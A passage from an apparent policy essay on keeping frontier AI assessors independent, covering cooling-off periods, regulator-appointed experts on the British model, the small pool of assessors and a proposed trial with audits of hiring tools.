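Cooling-off periods deal with assessors who used to work for the developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for moves in both directions. They cost little money but exclude a lot of talent, because people who recently worked at a frontier developer often know best where its problems are. A ban of several years might also discourage people from becoming assessors. A compromise would be to let the developer's recent employees advise the assessment team but not write its conclusions, much as some medical bodies let experts with industry ties join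 a discussion but not vote.

In a British skilled-person review, the financial regulator decides what questions the expert must answer, and the expert reports to the regulator as well as the firm. This brings in private expertise without giving the firm control of the scope. However, the firm often nominates the expert, subject to approval, and the same consultancies sell other services to the firms they review. The regulator can instead appoint the expert directly and bill the firm, but the expert may still come from a consultancy that sells the firm other services. The AI Office's right to appoint outside experts would allow something similar in Europe.

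None of these designs includes repeat checks by a second assessor, which may have been the most important part of Gujarat's reform. Any of them could add these for at least a sample of each assessor's work.

### Whether there are enough assessors

There are few frontier AI assessors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. METR has sent a team of six to Anthropic, and Apollo Research has sent one of the same size to OpenAI. If ten developers each needed a team of six for each of the four areas, the total would be 240 people. Rechecking a fifth of the work would take about 48 more. At the end of 2025, only a few hundred people worldwide assessed frontier AI full time, and some of them already worked for governments.

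A lottery also needs several suitable candidates for each job. In a narrow speciality such as testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, there may be two or three teams, and a conflict of interest could leave only one. The links that Bak-Coleman describes narrow the choice further, because a second opinion is not very independent if it comes from an organisation that shares funders and former colleagues with the first assessor.

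For the next few years, a regulator could choose assessors from this small group, pay them through a levy and set the questions, while training more people. Accenture's planned investment might help if its staff later worked for other clients or for a regulator. The shortage is a reason to phase in strict rules on former employment, but it doesn't justify letting each developer choose and pay its own assessor, since a regulator could hire the same people.

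Hiring tools are a better place to try the full Gujarat package. Britain alone has 84 specialist assurance firms, the audit calculations are fairly standard, and an inspector can repeat them cheaply. A city like New York could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fee on employers and recheck a sample of their results. It could also leave some employers under the old system for a year and compare the two groups. To learn which part of the package matters, it could vary one part at a time.
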